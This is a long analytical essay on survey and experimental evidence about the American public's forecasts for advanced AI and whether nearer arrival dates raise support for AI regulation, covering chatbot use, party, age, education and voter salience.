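The public's early dates for advanced AI predate the company chiefs' recent forecasts, so those forecasts did not create them. When YouGov surveyed Americans in 2018, they gave HLMI a better than even chance of arriving by 2028, and the median AIMS respondent in mid-2023 expected AGI in two years. Amodei and Altman made the predictions above in 2025. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors that imagines superhuman AI by the end of 2027, appeared that April. Such forecasts may have kept early dates in circulation, and older predictions, including Musk's, may have influenced the public before that.

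If people adopt someone else's date for advanced AI, the number of years they expect to wait should fall as that date approaches. A person who adopted Amodei's date of 2027 in early 2025 should have said "two years" then and "one year" in 2026. But the public's typical answer was about two years in both 2023 and 2025, so people probably weren't keeping track of anyone's forecast.

People also have reasons to discount what companies predict. Gallup found in 2026 that most Americans have little or no trust in businesses' use of AI, and that this trust had fallen. The forecasts can look like marketing, since a company that claims to be near AGI is also making its case to investors. Steve Dowling, a former tech executive, told Axios for *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) that AI CEOs' warnings were "part fundraising" and partly a way of justifying their companies' existence.

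Paul Keary, chief executive of the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives think AI leaders' warnings about job losses reflect real concern. How persuasive the warnings are depends largely on how listeners see the speaker's interests. A chief executive who says his product will wipe out white-collar jobs seems to be speaking against his own interest, which would normally make him more believable. Axios argues that the warning also serves him, because it implies that only a few companies can be trusted to build something so powerful. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was giving such warnings.

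If most people thought the claims were hype, they should also say that AI gets too much attention, but in Pew's 2025 survey only 21% of Americans said that people make AI out to be a bigger deal than it is. Another 36% said that people make it a smaller deal, and 36% said that they describe it about right. Yam said she had half expected people to feel saturated because she sees so many headlines herself. The question doesn't mention forecasts, so somebody who thinks AI's effect on children gets too little coverage could answer "smaller deal" and still dismiss AGI by 2027 as a sales pitch. Verasight's *74% of Americans expect the AI boom to continue* is consistent with Pew's result. In that poll, taken around New Year 2026, 15% expected the boom to crash during the year, though a boom in investment can continue without AGI.

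People can also believe a forecast while disliking the person who made it. Fortune (2026) reported that a wave of predictions about jobs had given Americans new reason to criticize AI, and that 56% of people in a February poll were anxious about it. In an NBC News poll cited by Axios, only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. AI chief executives also don't seem to think their message is working. According to The Star (2026), Altman had expected less resistance to AI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia felt that critics were winning "the battle of narratives". Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they were nervous about a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election. People could join such a movement because they believed the executives' dates, or because they distrusted the executives regardless of the dates.

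## How using AI, politics and background shape expectations

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used AI chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). These users can judge for themselves what AI can do instead of relying on what chief executives say. Their experience could change their forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, but it isn't obvious in which direction.

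### What a user could learn

Using AI could either shorten or lengthen people's timelines. Someone who has only read about AI might try it on her own work, find that it does better than she expected, and conclude that human-level AI is close. Or she might see the chatbot invent a source or fail to follow a simple instruction, and conclude that the companies are exaggerating.

Let $L$ be how capable she thinks AI is today, $H$ the level at which it would match people, and $r$ how much she thinks it improves each year. Her timeline is then roughly

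$$t = \frac{H - L}{r}.$$

Suppose someone puts human level at 100 and AI at 50, and thinks AI gains 5 points a year, so she expects to wait 10 years. If an afternoon of using AI impresses her and she raises its level to 60, the wait falls to 8 years, and if it disappoints her and she lowers the level to 40, the wait grows to 12. But if using several generations of chatbots convinces her that AI gains 10 points a year, the wait falls from 10 years to 5. Nobody can measure AI on a scale like this, but the example suggests that a sense of how fast AI improves can matter more than any single impression, and a half-hour experiment mostly changes impressions.

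*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) reports a little of both effects among researchers who used generative AI to design studies. Their average rating of its helpfulness across six design tasks rose from 3.25 to 3.57, and fixing its output took less effort than they had expected. But their rating of how much it sped them up fell from 3.53 to 3.21. These are simple before-and-after averages, and chance may explain part of the changes.

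Users can also misread their own experience. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers predicted that AI tools would speed them up by 24%. The tools slowed them down by 19%, but afterward the developers still believed they had worked about 20% faster. Tools have improved a great deal since, so the same prediction might now be right. But if people can misjudge something as measurable as their own working speed, using a chatbot for a few months may not teach them much about when AGI will arrive.

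### Experiments with a chatbot and an algorithmic boss

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, directly tested the effect of using ChatGPT. In July 2023 they surveyed 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. They randomly assigned 504 to do three tasks with ChatGPT and 537 to do the same tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They offered a bonus to the best tenth of each group.

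Everyone then rated how likely they were, over the next five years, to lose their job to AI or another machine, or to a person with better technological skills. Using ChatGPT raised neither rating on average. These questions were the closest the experiment came to measuring expected timelines, but they concerned only participants' own jobs, and no question covered when AI would match people.

The average combines some differences that run in opposite directions. Among people without a degree, 14% of those who used ChatGPT feared losing out to a more skilled person, compared with 6% of those who worked alone. Among women, the share was 7% with ChatGPT and 13% without it. Fear of the machine itself barely differed between these groups.

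General attitudes did change, with ChatGPT users 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to expect benefits from AI, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. But they were also more supportive of progressive social policy. The clearest increase was in support for government retraining, and it came entirely from men, whose support rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Support for government jobs and unemployment benefits rose less clearly. Users also placed themselves further to the left, perhaps to sound consistent with the policy answers they had just given.

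Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who expect to gain from AI start to worry about those who will lose. This could happen without anyone expecting advanced AI sooner. The drop in perceived threat could mean that people found ChatGPT less formidable than they had feared, which would imply longer timelines, or that they liked it. Most users rated it as useful, which is some evidence that they weren't disappointed. The experiment may also understate the effect of a first encounter, because participants already had accounts, although 23% said they never used the tool. The July 2023 version of ChatGPT was also far weaker than today's models.

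Another experiment, in February 2023, gave people experience of being managed by AI. Researchers invited 2,375 American workers on Mechanical Turk to do paid tasks, and 1,502 completed the final survey. Some workers were told that an algorithm had assigned their task, and others that a named member of staff had. Some got the better-paid task they wanted and others did not, though the work was secretly the same. Each worker also rated eight expert comments that were mostly hopeful about AI, mostly critical of it, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers whether they favored algorithms over human officials for decisions such as parole, police patrols and food stamps.

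Having an algorithm as a boss changed support for such uses of AI by between 0.001 and 0.010 on a standardized index, which was not distinguishable from zero, even among workers whom the algorithm had denied the better task. Workers did notice the algorithm, since those under it were less satisfied and put in less effort. Reading hopeful comments, by contrast, raised support by about 0.044, among both skeptics and supporters. Hopeful comments raised support for using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction by 12 percentage points, and critical comments lowered it by 8. Support for using AI in parole decisions hardly changed.

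Political scientists have long suspected that people keep personal experiences separate from public questions unless the media or politicians connect the two. If that is true of forecasts, a bad session with a chatbot would change someone's view of that chatbot, but it would take something like an article to change her view of AI. The experiment is only indirect evidence about timelines, because taking orders from an algorithm is very different from working with a capable assistant, and the outcome it measured was support for a policy.

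### Heavy users and non-users

Polls can compare people who use AI a lot with people who don't, although the two groups also differ in other ways. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about the effects of AI over the next ten years. The table gives the answers from June and July 2026, except those on medical research, which are from February and March. Heavy users are those who had used AI "many times" or almost every day in the past month.

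| Expected effect over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Very negative for jobs | 41% | 32% | 26% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Positive for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |

Heavy users of AI are much more hopeful about the country than other people are, but they are just as likely to expect AI to be bad for jobs. The jobs result is more informative about timelines. If heavy use convinced people that machines would soon match them at most work, heavy users should be more likely to expect harm to employment. They are not, and the harm they expect is less severe. They don't seem to think AI is weak, though, given their hopes for medicine. Heavy use appears to go with optimism about what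 AI will be good for, but there is little sign that it goes with particular views about when advanced AI will arrive.

The February and March survey shows a smaller gap, with 46% of non-users and 34% of heavy users expecting a negative effect on the country. Non-users' answers seem to have become more negative since then, while the share who were unsure fell from 23% to 15%. With about 200 non-users in each survey, an eight-point change is within the range of chance, but the 25-point gap between non-users and heavy users in the summer is not.

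Some people avoid AI because they already think badly of it, so the gap doesn't show that using AI causes optimism. In December 2025, nearly half of Americans who had not used AI for work or study told University of South Carolina researchers that distrust was the main reason, up from about a quarter a year earlier. Fear of losing jobs to AI did not predict who used it. Annenberg surveyed mostly the same people both times and could compare those who took up AI in between with those who didn't, but its published results don't include that comparison.

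The South Carolina researchers also built an "AI Exposure Index", which measures attitudes rather than use, including whether people accept professional uses of AI, expect benefits, trust their own ability to spot AI-written text, and play down risks such as lost jobs. A high score means optimism, so the finding that frequent users score higher only restates the link between use and optimism. It can't show that exposure shapes expectations. The researchers classed 44.9% of Americans as "exposed" and 46.9% as skeptical, but they divided people at the median score, which puts about half on each side whatever the public thinks.

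*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) uses separate ratings for what AI can do and whether it will do good. Heavier users gave higher ratings on both, and people generally rated AI's capabilities more favorably than its impact. But only 6.5% of participants were non-users, so the comparison with them is weak.

People who use AI tend to be more hopeful about it than those who don't, but Americans have become more pessimistic about its effect on jobs as use has grown. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share who had used AI to look into topics they were curious about rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%. If using AI makes people more hopeful, other factors have outweighed that effect.

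### Party

No study appears to have compared the dates people give for advanced AI with their party or ideology. Pollsters have come closest by asking whether it will arrive at all and whether AI is moving faster than people expected. The table combines two surveys. Bryson Gillette's, from autumn 2025, gives the shares who think expert-level and superhuman AI will be developed. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults about pace.

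| Group | Expert-level AI will come | Superhuman AI will come | AI is moving faster than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 73% | 65% | 58% |
| Independents | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| Republicans | 72% | 67% | 51% |
| Men | 76% | 68% | 45% |
| Women | 74% | 66% | 56% |
| College degree | 80% | 70% | 53% |
| No college degree | 72% | 65% | 50% |

Democrats and Republicans hardly differ on whether advanced AI will come. Independents are the most certain that it will, for no obvious reason. Democrats are somewhat more likely to say that the pace has surprised them, but people who are surprised may still expect advanced AI later than people who are not.

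The parties differ more about consequences. In Annenberg's summer survey, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for jobs, and 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected it to be bad for the environment. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that Democrats were more likely to expect AI to widen inequality between countries. In an Economist/YouGov poll from May and June, 46% of Republicans expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 28% negatively, while Democrats leaned negative. Democrats were also more likely to expect AI to affect their lives substantially.

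Democrats' expectation that AI will have bigger effects doesn't show that they have shorter timelines. A Democrat could expect a big effect because they think today's chatbots will cost people their jobs, whatever they think about AGI. People who consider AI more capable also don't necessarily expect it to matter more. In the same poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI already reasons as well as humans or better (42% of Republicans said this, while 43% said it reasons worse), yet they were also more likely to expect little or no effect on their lives.

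These differences may be fairly new. In the algorithmic-boss experiment, Democratic and Republican workers did not differ significantly in early 2023 in their support for using algorithms in public decisions. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues find clearer divisions in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians. They asked how AI would affect prices, product quality and workers, including whether it would replace or complement people's skills. Using latent class analysis, the method that sorted Swedes into three groups, they found four types of belief. Some people expect cheaper products and more effective workers, while a significant share see AI as a threat to both consumers and workers.

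People who see AI as a threat prefer policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt, and beliefs about AI already follow party lines. Borwein and colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the divide. Dolan (2026) points out in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that the survey captures one moment in two similar countries, and opinions could still shift. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes Magistro's plan to survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, which would show whether the beliefs are becoming more fixed. Because these beliefs are about who wins and loses, the project may not reveal whether the two sides expect advanced AI at different times.

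Some answers to survey questions about AI may reflect feelings about a political party rather than views of AI. In July 2026, YouGov asked Americans whether AI thinks better or worse than various people. More respondents said "better" than "worse", by 4 points when the comparison was with the average person, 13 points with Democrats and 15 points with Republicans. The public appeared to rate supporters of both major parties below the average person because each side marked the other down more than it marked itself up. Asked about individual politicians, 52% said that AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% that it thinks better than Joe Biden. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate AI above most of the public figures, but Democrats were more likely to rate it above Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk.

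By February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues, Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. In 2024, when a Democrat was president, Republicans were more skeptical. Political scientists have found that paying people for correct answers narrows partisan gaps on factual questions about the economy. The same method might work for short-range AI forecasts, which pollsters could score within a year. Until someone tries it, a partisan gap in AI forecasts would be hard to interpret, because it might reflect people's expectations or their political loyalties.

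### Age, gender, education and training

Polls disagree about whether young people are more optimistic about AI than older people. Pew found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years, compared with 37% of those 50 and older. Yet people under 50 are about twice as likely to use ChatGPT as older people. In Annenberg's summer survey, 47% of people under 30 gave a negative answer, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. Quinnipiac found that 81% of Generation Z expected fewer jobs, compared with 57% of the oldest generation, and Gallup reports that views of AI worsened most among young adults in 2026.

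But YouGov's poll for the Economist found adults under 45 less pessimistic than older people about the economy, and CBS News (2026), also polling with YouGov, found younger people less likely to expect job cuts. CBS suggested that familiarity with AI might explain this, but familiarity can't explain why the same age group is the most pessimistic in the other polls.

How the polls recruited respondents may explain more. Pew and Annenberg recruit their panels by random sampling and Quinnipiac calls random phone numbers, while people sign up for YouGov's panel themselves. Young people who choose to answer online surveys for rewards may be more at ease with technology than others their age. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the questions also differed, but it is a reason to be careful with claims that young people are AI optimists.

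Older people are slightly more likely to expect advanced AI to arrive. Bryson Gillette found that 79% of people 55 and over expected expert-level AI, compared with 72% of younger adults, and that 14% of the older group and 28% of the younger thought something would prevent superhuman AI. This fits the Swedish finding that older people gave somewhat earlier dates for two developments. It doesn't fit the idea that using AI leads people to expect advanced AI sooner, because younger adults use AI more. They are also more likely to say that it already reasons as well as people, and a higher $L$ in the formula above should mean a shorter wait. One possible explanation is that more young people expect governments or technical obstacles to get in the way.

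Gender seems to be linked to how people feel about AI, but hardly at all to their forecasts. In the Quinnipiac poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI, and women were more often surprised by its pace. But men and women were about equally likely to expect expert-level AI, and in Sweden gender had no significant link with the dates people gave. Americans with a degree were 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect expert-level AI, though education didn't predict the dates people gave in Sweden.

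Knowledge of AI is more strongly related to expectations, but the relationship depends on how pollsters measure knowledge. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do, and 77% of high scorers expected superhuman AI, compared with 54% of low scorers. When people rated their own knowledge, the relationship reversed at the highest levels. Among those who claimed basic or working knowledge, 70% thought superhuman AI was likely, compared with 59% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge. People who expect superhuman AI may have a slight advantage on the test, because the correct answer to some questions is that AI can already do the task. High scorers used AI about as often as everyone else, so heavier chatbot use doesn't seem to explain their knowledge.

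Technical training may bring people closer to the researchers' dates. Computing and engineering graduates in the 2018 YouGov survey gave somewhat longer timelines than other Americans. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) surveyed 326 students for *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, nearly 90% of whom used generative AI. About half of those who had taken a class on AI expected it to surpass humans at almost all tasks within 30 years, much closer to the researchers' 2047 than to the public's two to five years. Students who choose such a class may have had views on AI before they enrolled. Two of the survey's four authors also belonged to the university's AI Safety Student Team, whose contacts may have been more willing to respond.

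## Whether a nearer date makes people want government to act

Public forecasts can put pressure on lawmakers only if people who expect advanced AI soon want more from government than people who expect it later. In the most direct test of this, published in *The Journal of Politics* in 2025, Menon and Zhang gave randomly chosen Americans different arrival dates. The dates made little difference to what people wanted from government.

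### An arrival date in 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group read a different arrival date for this "transformative AI": 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no timeline.

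Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone), job retraining, limits on automation and more funding for AI research.

Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss or increase support for basic income, retraining or limits on automation, according to the abstract that UC Merced posted. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a forecast, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the control group, but no difference in policy preferences.

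Press accounts disagree about how the forecast date affects worry. UC Merced's news release says shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about their jobs, but later reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* also says the 2060 forecast caused more worry than the 2026 one. The abstract supports a modest rise in concern from reading any of the forecasts, but not the idea that a nearer date worries people more, or a general rule that a later one does.

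The 2060 result is also weak evidence by itself. One group's result can reach statistical significance while another's narrowly misses it, even if the two groups hardly differ. A direct comparison of the 2026 and 2060 groups would be more informative.

The experiment was large enough to catch a moderate effect but not a small one. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. The smallest difference between two groups of $n$ people that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

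$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{2}{610}} \approx 0.16$$

standard deviations. A nearer date could therefore have raised support by 0.05 or 0.1 standard deviations without Menon and Zhang being able to tell.

Zhang found a similar result in three earlier experiments, described in the Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019). Making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it.

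### Did people believe the dates?

Menon and Zhang suspect that the 2060 forecast worried people more because it seemed more credible than a claim that AI was about to take their jobs. They also describe beliefs about automation as very stable. According to UC Merced, the forecasts led readers to think automation might come somewhat sooner but did not meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur.

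This limits what the null result can show. Let $c$ be the share of readers who adopt the date they are given, and $b$ the change in policy support when someone does. The experiment measures the product:

$$\Delta = c \times b.$$

If one reader in ten accepts the date, and those readers' support for retraining rises by half a standard deviation, the average effect is 0.05 standard deviations, less than a third of what the experiment could reliably detect. A null result could therefore mean either that nearness doesn't matter, or that it matters a lot but a short text about experts persuaded almost nobody. In both cases, a campaigner would fail to create urgency by announcing a date, but the difference matters for predicting what voters would want if events convinced them that advanced AI was close.

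Besides disbelief, $c$ might be small because some people already expected AI that soon. The median AIMS respondent in 2023 expected AGI within two years, so a forecast of 2026 would not have been news to that person in March 2024. This may apply less to automation, since many people may expect AGI soon and still think their own job is safe. A near date should have more effect on people who trust the experts if disbelief is the main obstacle, and on people who had expected AI late if the main obstacle is that others already expected it soon. An experiment could check both explanations by asking participants when they expect AI before and after they read the text.

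The credibility account also doesn't easily explain why, according to ScienceBlog, the 2060 group worried more about losing a job within the next decade. Anyone who took 2060 literally should have felt safer about those years. Perhaps these readers responded to the list of threatened professions and paid little attention to the year.

The evidence that beliefs are "stubborn" is also limited. A single survey can show that people's beliefs changed little after they read one text, but not that they would give the same date a year later. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they could not track individuals over time. They also did not test how credible people found the forecasts.

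The experiment's subject and date limit how far its results apply to AI laws in general. It asked about jobs policies, and someone who hears that AI beyond human control could arrive by 2028 may want safety testing more than a basic income. AI has also improved greatly since March 2024, so people might now find a forecast two years ahead easier to believe. Support for retraining may have had little room to rise because the policy was already popular, but this explanation is less convincing for basic income, which divides Americans.

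A better test would separately measure whether the danger feels closer and whether people want something done about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) has a suitable design, though it is about science funding. Some participants spent about six minutes writing a personal account with an AI system, in which cuts to medical training grants left them waiting 14 months to see a specialist. Others read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured, or co-wrote something unrelated to policy. The study measured how close the issue felt and what people thought of the policy, and planned to test whether the feeling of closeness accounted for changes in opinion. The same design could estimate $c$ and $b$ separately if it used AI dates instead of hospital appointments.

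### Political stories and a petition

Other researchers have changed what people want from government without giving a date. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read a fictitious politician's statement about automation and AI, and others read no statement. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician combined the two messages and called the future uncertain.

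In the control group, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign a petition about it. The table shows how each statement changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
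| Is willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | no significant effect |

The pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by nearly seven points, so support still had room to rise. Battiston and colleagues also asked people for their chance of losing their job to automation or AI within five years, and the answers did not differ significantly between the groups. They conclude that people were worried about society more than about themselves. If so, a message about what AI will do to workers in general can increase demand for government action even when it doesn't change how soon people expect to lose their own jobs.

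Reading any of the three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies. Simply reading about the subject may also explain the pooled rise in concern in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

Demonstrations of what AI can already do might influence policy views more than predictions do. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos changed support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for traditional redistribution.

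The petition is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring political behavior. Participants could choose between an optimistic, a balanced and a pessimistic petition on Change.org, and could follow a link at the end of the survey to sign it. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Inconvenience may explain some of the drop, since the polling company did not allow the link to appear straight after the question. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so the table reports effects on stated willingness to sign.

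No statement made people more willing to sign. Tiredness might explain part of this, because people who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing, and the control group did not. But the pessimistic group did the same extra work, and its willingness did not fall significantly.

The quiz may also have driven away impatient people, as the minimum reading time may have done in the experiment with mock news articles. The control group ended up with 3,304 people, and the other groups with 2,650 to 2,773 each. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each group, up to a fifth of the people given a statement dropped out. The optimistic and pessimistic groups both had to take the quiz, and their demand for intervention differed by about nine points.

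The effects on policy preferences didn't last. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted intervention or which policies they preferred. In between, the US had held a presidential election and the German government had collapsed. One political speech is also a weaker influence than months of news coverage. Still, a message would probably need repeating to affect an election.

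### How much regulation people already want

Americans now strongly support rules on AI, whether or not they have an arrival date in mind. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September and found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

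In a Quinnipiac University poll published on September 30, 91% called it very or somewhat important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development. Asked what companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that most people preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

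The size of the majority depends on the options pollsters offer. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% thought there was too little government regulation of AI. In August, researchers at Rutgers University asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, and 59% chose strict and 25% minimal (*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*).

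In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favors stronger AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It paired most policies with the strongest objection to them and asked several questions in more than one version to test the effect of wording. Support for a ban on data centers was 57% in one version and 38% in another.

Mandatory safety and security standards held up better, with more support than every alternative, including a ban and no regulation. The AI Policy Institute is an advocacy group with an interest in that result, and its own staff decided which objections were strongest. But it also published the version in which a popular restriction lost majority support, and Quinnipiac, which doesn't campaign on AI, found even broader support for safety standards.

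People in other countries seem to have similar priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in seven countries, asking people to judge policy packages with randomly varied features to estimate how much each feature mattered. Participants strongly supported regulating AI and generally put safety ahead of innovation. They also preferred government rules to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. American voters are less sure about international rules. In a Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026, 51% wanted the country to coordinate AI regulation with others and 49% wanted it to act independently.

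### Would people with later dates want less?

None of these polls reveals whether people want regulation because they expect advanced AI soon. Support could be just as high among people who expect it in 2060. If a share $q$ of the public has short timelines, total support is

$$S = q\,s_{\text{near}} + (1-q)\,s_{\text{far}},$$

where $s_{\text{near}}$ and $s_{\text{far}}$ are the levels of support among people with short timelines and among everyone else. A poll that publishes only $S$ leaves both unknown.

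In the survey that Bryson Gillette conducted for the Future of Life Institute, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These totals are consistent with a strong link between the two views in either direction, or with no link. If the second figure is 73%, support could range from 100% among people with short timelines and about 47% among everyone else to about 45% among people with short timelines and 100% among everyone else.

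When nearly everyone gives the same answer to a poll question, people who expect advanced AI soon can't differ much from those who don't. If half the public expects it soon, 91% support for guardrails means that at least 82% of the other half supports them, so expecting AI soon could raise support by at most 18 points. Questions that divide people, such as whether to stop AI development or only slow it, would better show whether timelines affect support for government action.

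No pollster appears to have published the most useful table, which would show support for a specific law by the year in which people expect advanced AI. The table should also separate people who expect AI to be harmful from those who expect it to be good, because otherwise a link between early dates and support might only reflect general alarm. Bryson Gillette and the Sentience Institute already have the data, since each asked the same people about dates and policy. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, a February 2026 poll of 1,741 registered voters, could provide a rougher version. It found that 70% expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and that voters preferred rules even at the risk of losing America's lead in AI.

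The closest published breakdown groups people by what they expect AI to do, not by when they expect it to arrive. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 57% of people in an Annenberg survey who expected an equal mix of benefits and harms thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the small group who expected very positive effects, 43% wanted more regulation and 53% thought the amount was about right. Pessimists want more regulation than optimists, but many optimists want it too.

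Group comparisons in the Bryson Gillette survey give mixed evidence on whether people who expect expert-level AI are more likely to want government action. People who scored high on knowledge of what AI can do were more likely than low scorers to expect expert-level AI (86% versus 59%) and more supportive of strong regulation. People in households earning under $50,000 were less likely to expect it than those in households earning $100,000 or more (67% versus 82%), but an immediate pause was the second most popular policy among the poorer group and was not in the richer group's top three. These figures measure whether people expect expert-level AI at all, not when they expect it, and a pattern between groups may not hold for the individuals in them.

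Party differences are harder to explain by timelines. In 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to expect expert-level AI, yet a year later 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. The gap was much smaller in a YouGov poll from May and June 2026, at 71% and 66%. Different expectations about the arrival of advanced AI probably aren't why Democrats are more eager to slow it.

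Demand for government action also seems to have grown without a matching change in forecast dates. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was 49% in the 2023 AIMS survey, 63% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, and 71% in a YouGov poll that May. The median forecast for AGI was two years away in 2023, and in 2025 about half the public expected expert-level AI within two years. The pollsters used different questions and samples, so some of the rise may not be real. If it is real, the cause was probably something other than forecasts of an earlier date, such as experience with AI or news about its harms.

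### Support and salience

Wide support for AI regulation may have little effect on elections if few voters care enough about AI to choose a candidate because of it.

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter Free Systems, argues that Americans didn't care that much about AI, citing its absence from their 20 most important issues. In a January survey by Blue Rose, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue, which could still leave it with a low rank if it started near the bottom.

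Direct questions give a different impression. The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has opposed federal preemption (a national law that overrides state AI laws), surveyed voters nationally and in several states. Its report, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most Americans support strong regulation and are willing to vote against candidates because of their positions on AI. The researchers say they worded the questions as neutrally as they could. But it is easy to say yes to a pollster, and in an election voters have to weigh AI against prices, immigration and other issues. Most people who said they would sign the Change.org petition didn't, so stated intentions may overstate what people will do.

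The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expect AI to matter more in politics. Someone can expect this without planning to change their own vote.

Voters who care about AI may not know whom to support. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Some people also doubt that they can influence AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in a story carried by Fortune that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

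Researchers disagree about whether politicians would gain by taking up AI. Matt Levendusky of the Annenberg Public Policy Center thinks either party could benefit, because concern about AI crosses party lines and the public is waiting to see what politicians do. Battiston and colleagues think their experiment explains why parties have held back. None of the political statements they tested made people more willing to sign a petition, and the public tended toward a middle position that gives parties little to disagree about. Their survey dates from 2024, though, and data centers had become prominent in some major races before the 2026 midterms.

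A nearer date might raise the salience of AI policy even if it leaves support unchanged. Someone who favors safety standards whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060 may care about them much more if she expects 2028. Now that support is so high, timelines more plausibly affect salience than support, and the two experiments don't rule this out. Menon and Zhang report effects on concern and policy support, but not on how people rank AI against other issues. Battiston and colleagues measured willingness to sign a petition, but their statements contained no arrival dates.

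To test whether a nearer date makes AI matter more to people, researchers could give participants different dates and then ask them to name the country's most important problems before mentioning AI again. Participants could also choose between candidates whose positions on AI, prices and immigration vary at random, as the policy features did in Lundgren and Tallberg's study. If people who read "2028" were more willing than the other groups to give up their preferred position on prices to get the one they wanted on AI, the date would have changed how much AI mattered to their vote, even if every group supported the same laws.

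## Whose expectations lawmakers hear and share

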